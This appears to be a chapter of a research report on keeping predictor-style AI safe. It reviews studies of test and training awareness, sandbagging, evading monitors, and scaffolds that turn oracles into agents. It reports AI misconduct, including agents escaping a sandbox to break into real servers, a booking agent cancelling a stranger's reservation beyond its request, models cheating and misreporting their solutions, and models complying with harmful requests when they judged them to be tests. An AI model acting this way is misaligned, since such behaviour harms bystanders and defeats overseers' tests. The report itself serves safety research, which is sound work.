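In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) studied whether models recognize a test without being asked about it. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. In each pair, one request mentioned a plausible website or organization, and the other hinted that it was fictitious, such as by including "mockplatform" in a web address. They gave the requests to three open models that write out their reasoning before answering, and had another AI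 mark passages that mentioned a possible test. On requests set aside for evaluation, the models mentioned a possible test 12 to 23 percent of the time.

A probe could distinguish the internal activity behind these passages from that behind ordinary reasoning with 93 to 95 percent accuracy. The researchers then edited the models' weights along the direction the probe had found, to make such reasoning more or less common. Finally, they gave the models 150 pairs of harmful tasks, such as forging a transcript from Stanford University or from "Test University". The models carried out the realistic tasks at these rates:

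| Model | Unedited | Edited to be less aware of tests | Edited to be more aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.3% | 27.5% |

All three models complied more when they were more aware, though Qwen3 only slightly. One possible reason is that forging a document harms nobody if the request is only an exercise. Consistent with this, the unedited models carried out the fictitious tasks 1.7 to 1.9 times as often as the realistic ones. Qwen3 also complied twice as often when it was less aware, so its suspicion of being tested had apparently been reducing its compliance.

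Both edits raised Qwen3's compliance, and the edits that reduced awareness could be up to five times as strong as the others, so some of the change may come from altering the weights rather than from changing awareness. The edits also made no significant difference to how often the AI judge rated the models as complying with the other harmful requests. Still, the experiment shows fairly well that evaluators can't correct for test awareness by assuming it always makes a model look safer.

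Newer commercial models seem to recognize tests more often. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites figures from Anthropic's internal analysis of its simulated behavior tests. An AI investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge scored it for awareness out of 10. A score of 6 means that the investigator connected the awareness to a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

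cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't estimate how this awareness changes the model's behavior, in either direction or size. This is a serious gap, because the 43 percent could include choices that made the model look better and choices that made it look worse.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, contains examples of both. In one test, a simulated user grew heavily dependent on the model over many months. The model handled this well, declining to make major decisions for the user and suggesting a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, but when Anthropic translated an early version's internal activity into text, the result included "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". In other cases, the model internally represented the situation as a fake test of whether it would refuse, and complied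 anyway.

The evaluation group Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1 percent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's, since the tests and definitions differ. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests show about the model's behavior outside testing.

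All these models received further training after the prediction stage, so the figures don't measure how often a pure predictor would notice a test.

### Models that notice training

A model that recognizes that it is being trained could give the answers its trainers want until training ends. Earlier work tested this ability by asking whether a text belonged to the model's training data. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, LawZero, 2026) examined a clue in the model's activations rather than in the text.

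*Dropout* sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero and scales up the rest. Some engineers use it during training to make a network more robust, then switch it off when the network is in use. If a model could detect dropout, it would have evidence that it was in training, regardless of what text it was reading.

The researchers showed each of eight open models two sentences and disturbed its internal activity while it processed one of them, using either dropout or *Gaussian noise*, which adds a small random amount to each value. They then asked the model which sentence it was processing when the disturbance occurred. With a strong enough disturbance, every model reached about 80 percent accuracy or better, and most reached 100 percent.

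The researchers checked whether the models tended to pick the disturbed sentence whatever the question. They disturbed one of two sentences and asked something easy, such as which was about animals. At the disturbance strengths used in later experiments, the models still answered at least 95 percent of these questions correctly.

Naming the disturbance was harder. Only two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, became better at identifying both dropout and noise as the disturbance grew stronger. When the choices were "masking" for dropout and "jitter" for noise, Qwen3-32B identified noise correctly up to 87 percent of the time. Fifty pairs of unrelated labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", didn't produce the same pattern. The models could somehow connect training text about dropout and noise with the disturbances inside them.

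The only pure predictor in the study was the base version of Olmo 3.1, which had completed only the prediction stage of training. It located the disturbed sentence more often than chance, and every later version did so more than 95 percent of the time. But when the base model was given a single sentence and had to judge whether that sentence had been disturbed, it did no better than chance. Training on prediction alone seems to produce some of this ability, and further training seems to add much more.

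None of this shows that a model uses dropout to recognize training. Judging by their technical reports, the tested models had never encountered either disturbance in training. Developers could also easily remove this clue, since many already train without dropout.

Other clues are harder to remove. Fornasiere and colleagues quote an Anthropic report that recent models "can distinguish the training and deployment distributions". Models also reason about what is scoring them during reinforcement learning. Anthropic searched Mythos 5.1's training for reasoning about a grader, counting only tasks whose instructions hadn't mentioned one. It found such reasoning in most of the long coding tasks at the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate changed little afterward. In training tasks about alignment and good conduct, the rate was about 5 percent at the end of reinforcement learning.

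OpenAI uses the term *metagaming* for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task. Metagaming is harmless by itself, but a model needs it to get around monitoring or safety training. It also doesn't make a model careful. In one OpenAI cybersecurity test, agents escaped their sandbox and kept breaking into real servers at the AI company Hugging Face. According to the passages that Fornasiere and colleagues quote, the agents knew about the test and were reasoning at the time about how to satisfy its grader.

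### Failing on purpose

A model that recognizes a capability test can deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task 60 percent of the time, but it recognizes half the tests and fails those on purpose. Evaluators will measure a success rate of about 30 percent. Running ten times as many tests will make their estimate more precise but won't correct it. If the model recognizes every test and fails on purpose, evaluators can't infer what it can do from even 30,000 failures in a row.

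Treating a failed test as evidence of inability assumes that the system was trying, which is partly a claim about its motives. A system with no goals has no reason to sandbag, but a developer who makes the capability-limited argument because the system's goals are unknown can't assume that it was trying.

Anthropic looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in 500 transcripts from chemical and biological tests of a version of Mythos 5.1 with its refusals removed, and in 300 from cybersecurity tests of the released model. An AI grader scored every transcript for sandbagging, and none scored above 1 out of 10. This is mildly reassuring, but reading transcripts may not be enough to detect sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform and evade its monitors, it could do so undetected. This shows that the model can hide underperformance, but isn't evidence that it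 does so uninstructed.

Evaluators can instead try to disrupt the strategy. Fornasiere and colleagues mention one method, adding Gaussian noise to a model's weights. Noise normally makes a model worse, so one that improves was probably holding back. Their results suggest a possible weakness in this method. If models can detect noise in their activity, they might detect this test too, although noise in the weights may not be detectable in the same way. Evaluators can also train the model directly on the dangerous task, but a model that recognizes training might resist that as well.

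### Behaving well for the examiner

Evaluators who look for hidden goals often set a trap, a situation where a false or forbidden answer would seem to serve such a goal. If a predictor can recognize traps, passing the test may be almost no evidence that it lacks a hidden goal. Suppose 1 in 100 predictors has a hidden goal and fails 90 percent of the traps it doesn't notice, while honest predictors always pass. If the predictors with hidden goals never notice the trap, a pass reduces the probability of a hidden goal from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. But if they recognize 95 percent of traps and behave well in those, they pass about 95.5 percent of the time, and a pass reduces the probability only to 0.96 percent.

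An informal experiment suggests how large the difference can be in a current model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the instructions began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. This statement reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent.

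peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. It covers one task and measures what a model does when told about a test, not how often it notices one unaided. But an evaluator who saw only the 7 percent would have badly underestimated how often the model cheats when it has no such warning. Fable 5.2 also cheated so rarely on most of the tasks in a wider benchmark that peralice briefly thought Anthropic might have solved the problem. On a closer look, the model had been making false claims about its solutions.

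A bad test result can mislead too. A model that forges a transcript for "Test University" may have concluded that the request is harmless make-believe. But it might reach the same conclusion about a real request. Anthropic now measures how often models do something seriously harmful after deciding that their situation isn't real. It found this behavior significantly less often in Mythos 5.1 than in its predecessor, Mythos 5.

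### When the predicted AI is the predictor

A text predictor with no goals can still look as if it behaves well only when watched. Suppose its training data usually shows AIs being polite and obedient in safety tests, but not in stories about escape. The most accurate continuation then depends on which kind of passage the predictor is given. In a test, it will write obedient replies because transcripts of tests usually contain them.

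Suppose the predictor infers that it is the AI in the passage. An operator tells the AI that it will be shut down, and AIs resist in 30 percent of similar passages in the training data. About 30 percent of the time, the predictor will write a reply in which the AI resists. No other AI's behavior could prove this forecast wrong, because the AI does whatever the predictor writes.

Retraining can make AIs more likely to resist. If a model resists 30 percent of the time, and people are three times as likely to publish a transcript when it does, resistance will appear in about 56 percent of published transcripts. A new model that learned only from those would resist 56 percent of the time, and its successor, trained the same way, 79 percent. The effect would be far weaker in practice because real training data contain much else and developers filter them. But text about how AIs behave could partly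 cause AIs to behave that way, much as a forecast of a bank run can cause one.

Some evidence suggests that descriptions alone can change a model's behavior. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* reports that in the experiments behind *Taken out of context*, models passed a test after further training on a description of it, with no examples. Similarly, a model trained on text saying that a certain chatbot always answers in German might answer in German when playing that chatbot. The experiments with insecure code also showed that training text can change a model's apparent character well beyond the text's subject. OpenAI counts changes to the composition of its pretraining data among the alignment improvements in GPT-6 Astra. None of this establishes how much of an ordinary model's behavior comes from what people have written about AI.

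LawZero's contextualization should help avoid self-prediction, because the predictor can then answer a factual question without predicting what any AI would say. Long-term effects still require self-prediction. The guardrail's question specifies the answer the system might give today, but the harm may depend on what the system tells the same person next week, so the predictor has to forecast its own later answers to estimate that harm.

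### Keeping a predictor ignorant of itself

Developers could filter text about language models, AI tests and the predictor itself out of the training data. This would make deception harder, but it would also remove much of computer science. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues planned to use their predictor as a guardrail for AI agents and a tool for AI research, and a system that knows nothing about AI would be bad at both. The filter would also have to catch indirect clues, such as the skewed selection of training text.

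Contextualization works against this filter, because any of the predictor's published answers that enter a later dataset arrive clearly labeled as the predictor's.

It might be more practical to remove the differences between tests and ordinary use. Anthropic bases some of its simulated tests on real sessions from inside the company. It does so sparingly, because one model's transcripts look unnatural to the next and a test can become too closely fitted to one situation. Flaws in a simulated computer can also reveal to the model that it is being tested. Evaluators could edit the model to suppress this awareness, as Abdelnabi and Salem showed, but they would then be testing a different model from the one people use.

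Another approach, suggested by Bengio and colleagues, is to leave the system's knowledge in place but ask it for predictions about a simulated world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect. The forecast depends heavily on how that world is defined. Suppose a hospital has followed the predictor's advice for two years and cut its infections by half. In a world where the predictor never existed, the hospital would have twice as many infections today. In a world where it vanished this morning, infections would be low but might rise. In a world where it exists but nobody reads this one answer, infections would probably stay low. This last version distorts the forecast least because it removes only the influence of the current answer.

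A guardrail can't assume that an answer has no effect, because it would then let every answer pass. Bengio and colleagues propose using a second instance of the system as the guardrail. One instance could then answer as if it had no influence, and the other could estimate the influence of that answer. But if both are copies of one network, the copy told to ignore its influence still has knowledge of that influence in its weights.

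The 2025 plan also rules out persistent recurrence, in which information keeps circulating through the system from one query to the next. Without a memory, a predictor can't collect clues over many conversations about whether it is being tested. This offers less protection when one message is enough, as it was for the models that suspected a test after a single request. The restriction mainly makes long projects harder. A scientist who uses the predictor for a year needs someone or something to keep notes, and if the scaffold feeds those notes back to the predictor, it has a memory again. Published answers that return in the next training dataset also act as a memory, though a slower one.

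### A map without a "you are here" mark

A predictor needs a model of itself to answer questions about a society that uses it, though not to answer questions about molecules or asteroids. Leaving out the self-model would cause errors like the *anvil problem*, named after an imagined AI that predicts no harm from dropping an anvil on its own computer because its model of the world doesn't include that computer. A predictor without a self-model couldn't predict what would happen to a hospital that uses it if the predictor went offline.

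An intermediate option is for a predictor to know that a certain system in Montréal publishes forecasts and that banks react to them, without representing itself as that system. Similarly, a city map can show the kiosk where it hangs without a "you are here" mark. Leaving out the mark removes no information about the city, but a visitor can't use the map to find the way home. Answering LawZero's questions about interventions requires only this kind of knowledge, because in those questions the published forecast is one more event in the world.

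To deceive people by slanting an answer for its effects, a predictor has to link the answer it is producing now with the forecast that people will read. A capable predictor could probably infer this link. If it has learned that the system in Montréal receives questions in a certain format, and it is processing a question in that format, it needs only a short inference to conclude that it is that system. The dropout experiments suggest another route, since some models could already match a written description of a process to their own internal activity.

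Developers can still use these measures to make deception harder, particularly in weaker models, but they would be unwise to rely on a highly capable predictor's ignorance. The motivation-limited argument should hold even if the predictor knows what it is, when people are testing it, and who will read its answers.

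## What people and software do with the answers

A predictor that can only display a number still affects the world if somebody acts on it. Suppose a hospital buys a predictor that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At first, doctors read the estimate alongside everything else they know about the patient. A year later, the hospital requires nurses to start antibiotics whenever the estimate exceeds 30 percent. Later still, engineers connect the predictor to the pharmacy system, and software orders the drugs.

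Nobody has changed the predictor, but its practical affordances have grown at each step:

| Who acts on the estimate | What the predictor can bring about | What can stop a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor who weighs it | Treatment, when the doctor agrees | The doctor's own judgment |
| A hospital with a fixed rule | Treatment of every patient above 30 percent | A nurse willing to break the rule |
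| Software connected to the pharmacy | Drug orders at any hour, with no reader | Limits that engineers built into the software |

The capability-limited argument has to cover how people actually use the predictor, which may differ from the use its developers had in mind. Small errors matter more when a fixed rule replaces a doctor's judgment. A shift from 29 to 31 percent would hardly change a doctor's mind, but if the rule is to prescribe antibiotics above 30 percent, the same shift determines whether the patient gets them.

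### How closely people follow advice

The doctor's judgment protects patients only if the doctor can tell good estimates from bad ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines *over-reliance* as accepting incorrect advice and *under-reliance* as rejecting correct advice. Experiments have found many cases of both.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who could decline to answer any question. The questions were about tiny visual details in films, such as the color of a cartoon turtle. The researchers chose these because the AI model they used nearly always got them wrong, so following its advice couldn't be a sensible shortcut. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44 percent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 3 percent.

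In another experiment, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 percent, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 points. Paying participants ten cents for each right answer and charging them ten cents for each wrong one helped somewhat, but people with AI still got only 17 percent right, compared with 33 percent for people without it. Even when the advice appeared on the screen without being requested, as the hospital's estimate would, the share of declined questions fell from 35 to 1 percent.

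The questions were trivial and deliberately unfair to the AI, so these figures don't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary life. Doctors may also be more careful with their patients than volunteers are with ten cents at stake.

People learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out how its advice turned out. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave participants 30 hard two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with an adviser. In the first four conversations, some AI assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, assistants with a helpful record persuaded them 67 percent of the time, and those with an unhelpful record 21 percent. Without this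 feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, and the researchers concluded that a good record made no difference.

Trust in the assistants usually started high and fell after bad experiences, rather than growing with good ones. In an experiment comparing AI and human advisers, participants followed the AI's advice 83 percent of the time and the humans' advice 65 percent.

An adviser can also exploit a good record. In the first experiment, assistants gave four correct answers and then shifted people's confidence toward a false one by about 46 points on average. This group had only 24 participants, but the result suggests that a deceptively aligned predictor could benefit from a run of honest answers.

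In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75 percent of the time. Participants rejected 30.5 percent of it, and about two thirds of what they rejected was correct. If every decision had two options, participants were right about 64 percent of the time and would have done better by always following the advice. A richer display of the advice made them more trusting but no better at telling right advice from wrong. They accepted more of the correct advice (77 percent instead of 68) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35 percent instead of 44).

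Putting a doctor between the predictor and the patient is therefore weak protection by itself. Developers who rely on it should show that the doctor gets timely feedback and can recognize the predictor's errors.

### Honest influence and manipulation

Developers can also make a model persuasive on purpose. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. In most conversations, the model had instructions to move the person toward an assigned position. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. A month after participants talked with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained.

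Giving the model personal details about the user added less than one point. Making the model larger added about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. A simple selection method helped more. At each turn, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies, a second model predicted how far each would change the user's mind, and software sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model.

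The selection method didn't alter the model that wrote the replies, but it gave the whole system a goal, because the system chose its outputs for their effects. The researchers also checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and found that the techniques that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

Correct warnings and manipulation can both change people's minds, so a change of opinion isn't evidence of either honesty or manipulation. Jones and colleagues found that assistants arguing for the truth had an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answer. They also found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

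In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it leaves users with false beliefs or value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or leads them to act against their values. By this definition, deferring to an adviser is not disempowering in itself.

One study used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The most common severe problem, a serious potential to distort the user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Other users handed personal decisions to Claude. Some asked it for the exact wording of romantic messages, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and apparently sent the messages with little or no change. A few people later regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

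The ratings mostly measure the potential for harm, because the researchers usually couldn't see what users did next. Even a low rate can affect many people. At one in 2,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 50,000 such conversations daily.

The motivation-limited argument needs a different test, based on how the system chose its words. An honest adviser would give the same answer even if that answer were going to have the opposite effect. If a predictor tells a smoker how many years smoking takes off the average smoker's life, and the smoker quits, the predictor has had a large influence. But it would have given the same figure to someone who responded by smoking more. The system that picked the most persuasive of 12 replies fails this test even when every sentence it sends is true. The model that answered the film questions misled people only because its answers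 were wrong.

User approval doesn't reliably detect either problem. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. This is good evidence for LawZero's rule against training on user ratings, since training on them would reward some of the behavior that users later regret.

### When advice becomes routine

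A hundred doctors with different habits make different mistakes, but if they all follow one predictor that underestimates the risk of sepsis in patients who take steroids, they will all miss sepsis in those patients.

A fixed rule can also remove the feedback people need to calibrate their trust. Suppose 100 patients exceed the 30 percent threshold, all get antibiotics, and 5 develop sepsis. The staff can't tell whether the drugs saved 35 people or most of the 100 were never in danger. If doctors had sometimes ignored the estimate, there would at least be some cases for comparison.

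People may also lose the skill to check the system. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, describes how this happened in advanced chess, where a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, but later human players mainly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and a human check was by then making the team worse.

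The essay also reconsiders Google Maps, Karnofsky's standard example of a harmless tool. So many drivers follow its directions that it can change the traffic of a whole city, even though it doesn't control any traffic lights. Gwern calls the drivers "appendages" of the tool, and notes that giving each driver the fastest individual route can make everyone slower.

### A loop around a predictor

A scaffold can act on answers without any reader. People give it a goal and a means of carrying out actions, and ordinary software does the rest. Suppose somebody is fourth on the waitlist for a full gym class and wants a place. The scaffold could work as follows:

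1. It lists some possible actions and asks the predictor how likely the user is to get a place after each one.
2. It chooses the action with the highest probability.
3. It carries out that action, for example by sending a message to the gym's website.
4. It records what happened.
5. It returns to the first step, with the result added to the information it gives the predictor.

In symbols, with *G* for the goal, *h*ₜ for the record so far and *a* for a possible action, the scaffold chooses

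*a*ₜ = arg max *Q*(*G* | *h*ₜ, *do*(*a*))

Suppose the predictor estimates a 10 percent chance of success for waiting, 15 percent for phoning the gym and 60 percent for canceling other people's bookings through a flaw in the website. All three estimates may be honest and accurate, and the scaffold will still cancel the bookings. If the website blocks the attempt, the next query will include that failure, and the scaffold will try whichever option then has the highest estimate.

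A software scaffold that keeps querying a predictor to pursue a goal is goal-directed, although the predictor has no goal and needn't remember anything between queries. The loop is even simpler with a text predictor, because the software can prompt it to continue a transcript in which a capable assistant pursues the goal, then carry out each action the assistant takes.

Something very like the gym example has happened. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an Australian user who asked an agent running on Claude whether it could move him up from fourth place on a class waitlist. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was canceling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the waitlist. The user hadn't asked for this and immediately told the agent to reverse it, but the agent couldn't restore the booking. Claude has been trained to do much more than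 predict, but a pure predictor inside the loop could lead to the same result.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) uses a similar model of an agent. A policy reads the context, requests a program, receives its output and chooses again. A run is unsafe if the policy ever requests a program from a specified dangerous set. Engineers can keep those programs out of the agent's reach only if they know which ones are dangerous, and they probably wouldn't have identified the gym's cancellation function as one of them.

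### Why people turn tools into agents

In the title of Gwern's essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs," "want" is a figure of speech for the reasons that users and developers have to remove the person between a tool's answer and the resulting action.

One reason to remove people from decisions is speed. Suppose a predictor takes two minutes to suggest a trade and a person takes another two minutes to approve it. Making the predictor a hundred times faster reduces the total from 240 seconds to about 121. Removing the person as well reduces it to about one second. The faster the predictor gets, the larger the share of the remaining time its owners can save by removing the person. Genewein and colleagues expect the same pressure to remove people across the economy, because any tasks that still need them will become bottlenecks.

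Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do everything a tool can, since it can limit itself to answering, and it can also choose what to learn from. Suppose a drug is toxic above one of 1,000 possible doses. A system that chooses its own tests can halve the remaining range each time and find the limit in about ten tests. A system that learns from randomly chosen doses needs on the order of a thousand tests for the same precision.

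*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might itself recommend being turned into an agent. The AI is one of the resources available to its user, so if the user asks for the best plan that uses those resources, the answer may be to put the AI in charge.

The economic half of Gwern's argument has held up well. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI companies are trying to build agents because their customers want them. Bengio accepts in the interview with 80,000 Hours that the world is demanding and building agents. Agents can also do valuable work. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI project that translated about 500,000 lines of software from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Gwern's essay links to the researcher Eric Drexler's opposing argument that specialized tools would win economically.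 Specialized predictors are still common, but the leading companies now compete to sell agents.

The technical half needs more qualification. Many of the "actions" that Gwern lists take place inside the computer, such as concentrating on part of an input, spending longer on a hard problem or selecting which existing examples to train on. A predictor can do all of this without preferences about the outside world, and consequence-invariant training allows it as long as the effects of deployed answers don't influence the training. Language models also learned most of what they know by predicting fixed text, and developers turned them into agents afterward. Reinforcement learning can still add a great deal. Gwern's example is AlphaGo, which first learned to predict human Go moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

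The main limitation of LawZero's predictor is that it cannot run experiments. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, if two theories fit the existing data equally well, it averages their predictions and does not try to find out which is right. Researchers could ask it which experiment would best distinguish the theories and then run that experiment themselves, but progress would again be limited by how fast people work.

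### Keeping the agency in readable code

LawZero expects that people will use agents. It suggests keeping the goal in the scaffold, where people can read it, and having the predictor check each proposed action.

In Lu and Bengio's example, a scaffold proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair a flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Other software compares these estimates with limits people have set, then allows the action, asks a person to approve it or switches to something safer. A further layer, the *harness*, controls the agent's tools, permissions and network connections. A harness that offered only the buttons an ordinary customer sees would have stopped the gym agent regardless of the predictor's estimates.

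The proposals don't have to come from a trustworthy source. Fornasiere and colleagues plan to let a *generator* produce ideas freely, including misleading ones, because a neutral *estimator* will evaluate them. They compare this with checking a proof from somebody you don't trust. The comparison is a little generous, since a proof checker can verify every step, whereas the estimator can only give the probability that a proposal will cause harm.

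The scaffold's code shows the agent's goal, but the agent's actions also depend on the predictor's answers, so an auditor can't predict them from the goal alone. For example, an auditor who reads "maximize the chance of a place in the class" won't learn from it that the agent is going to cancel a stranger's booking.

The 80,000 Hours interviewer raised the criticism that an oracle like this would be too easy to turn into an agent. Bengio replied that LawZero intends to do this itself while preserving the safety guarantees. The agent would estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. In the gym example, canceling bookings might have a 60 percent chance of getting the user a place but only a 1 percent chance of doing so without harming anyone. Phoning might have a 15 percent chance of achieving both, so the agent would phone. This works only if the safety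 goal covers harm to other customers.

Bengio also worries that an agent trained separately from its guardrail could learn which harmful proposals the guardrail wrongly accepts. No guardrail is perfect, and Bengio considers a fully adversarial contest between the two hopeless. He proposes using one network as both agent and guardrail and training the two roles together, so that developers can prevent the agent from optimizing hard in areas where the guardrail is uncertain.

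This is a sensible response to the problem, but it is still a plan, and LawZero's theorem doesn't cover agents. Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent needs a cautious default action for when the guardrail rejects its proposal. A question-answering system can stay silent, but a program driving a car at 100 kilometers an hour can't do nothing. Bengio expects the full agent to need about as much computing power as the leading models, more than LawZero can afford alone.

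Early evidence on similar guardrails is mixed. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested agents whose software used predictions of what their actions would cause. Blocking actions based on these predictions sometimes gave useful protection, but the benefit varied between models and environments. Blocking could also leave more tasks unfinished, and it cost much more to run. Giving the predictions a larger role didn't steadily improve safety. LawZero hopes that its training will produce more reliable predictions, but a scaffold can still use them badly.

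### Is an oracle that people use an agent?

A system is not necessarily an agent just because people act on its advice, though one participant in the debate about robot code claimed that it is. If someone connects a thermometer to a heater that switches on below 20 degrees, the two together will keep a room warm even on cold nights or with a window open. In a limited sense, they behave like an agent that wants a warm room. But suppose an electrician wires the heater the wrong way round, so that it switches on above 20 degrees. In a room at 18 degrees, the thermometer still reads 18, and the heater stays off. An agent that wanted warmth, understood the wiring and could choose its reading would report a higher temperature, such as 25, to turn the heater on.

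An honest oracle, like a thermometer, does not choose its outputs for their consequences. LawZero says a system "cares" about the consequences of its outputs when those consequences influence the outputs. Even if a forecast would be self-fulfilling, an oracle can report this without preferring one outcome.

The difference matters when people add safeguards. If the hospital requires a second opinion on every sepsis estimate, an honest predictor won't change its estimates to get past the second doctor, while an agent that wanted more patients on antibiotics might. The strong claim is therefore wrong about the oracle alone, but much closer to the truth about an oracle inside a scaffold, because the loop as a whole searches for ways around obstacles. Operators should treat the whole system as an agent, even if they have excellent evidence that the predictor inside has no goals.

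Customers' choices can also make the oracles in use less neutral over time. Suppose one oracle in ten happens to tell people slightly too often that their plans will succeed. If customers renew 90 percent of their subscriptions to these oracles each year and 60 percent of those to the others, the flattering oracles' share of the remaining subscriptions will grow from 10 percent to about 46 percent in five years. This can happen even if every developer follows LawZero's rule perfectly, because the rule doesn't apply to customers, who can choose an oracle for the effect its answers have on them.

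## Using both arguments in one safety case

When someone has to decide whether a hospital or a ministry may use a particular predictor, its developers will probably have some evidence that it can't do serious harm and some evidence that it has no inclination to, but neither will be conclusive. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industries such as aerospace, nuclear power and car making used safety cases long before AI developers did (Feakins, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*).

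### Building the case

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the method to advanced AI. The developers must show that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period is below some threshold, such as 0.1 percent. Suppose a health ministry wants a question-answering system to estimate how likely each new drug is to cause serious side effects. The developers would go through six steps:

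1. Describe everything the ministry will switch on, including the predictor, its guardrail, the surrounding software and the pharmacists who read the answers.
2. Replace "no catastrophe" with specific outcomes, such as "The system won't get a harmful drug approved by slanting its estimates."
3. Justify assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can steal the model and that no software approves drugs automatically.
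4. Divide the whole into parts small enough to analyze.
5. Show that each part is unlikely to cause one of the outcomes by itself.
6. Show that the parts are unlikely to cause one together, as two copies of a predictor might by splitting a message between them.

The result is usually a diagram in which each claim branches into smaller claims until every branch ends in evidence. Reviewers then look for *defeaters*, which are reasons a claim could be false despite its evidence.

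People who write a safety case tend to overlook some dangers, and the evaluators may miss them too. Clymer and colleagues therefore want outside experts to write an opposing "risk case", so that evaluators hear both sides, as in a trial.

### Why the robber won't steal the diamond

Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four types, which they explain by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond.

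| Type | The robber | The ministry's system |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Is an infant | Is too weak to cause the harm even with no restrictions |
| Control | Is in jail | Could cause the harm, but can only send a probability that pharmacists check |
| Trustworthiness | Does not steal | Could cause the harm, but reliably behaves as intended |
| Deference | Is no threat, says the head of the security service | Is safe, according to a credible AI adviser |

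The capability-limited argument covers both inability and control. Trustworthiness is broader than the motivation-limited argument because it also requires the system to resist misuse, such as the poisoner asking about untraceable drugs.

An inability argument starts with a *red team*, a group that plays the attacker. The team lists ways the system could cause the harm and designs safe tasks that require the same skills. The system must fail these tasks even after the team has trained it on them. It should also fail easier versions, to show a margin of safety between what it can do and what would be dangerous. Clymer and colleagues rate this evidence as practical and potentially strong, but say it scales poorly. They expect any AI that could automate half of all cognitive work to have some of the dangerous skills.

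Later work keeps most of this scheme. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) groups control and inherent limits under "capability-limited claims", but it also counts training a model to refuse dangerous requests as an inherent limit. This seems to be a mistake, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. An assessor who treats refusals as evidence of inability may also count them again as evidence about the model's motives.

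### Between a locked door and a clear conscience

In a series of essays on the alignment problem, Joe Carlsmith calls shaping what an AI could do *option control* and shaping what it wants *motivation control*. He thinks researchers have concentrated too much on two extremes: an AI that people could trust with any amount of power, and safeguards that would hold against the worst possible motives. The low-bandwidth oracle is close to the second extreme. Most good behavior among people comes from a mixture of both kinds of control, as when societies make crime difficult and also teach children that it is wrong.

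Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to live on the run. Suppose her present job is worth 3 to her, a successful theft 10 and a failed one −8 (these values are invented). Trying to steal is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1, which is less than 3, so she keeps her job.

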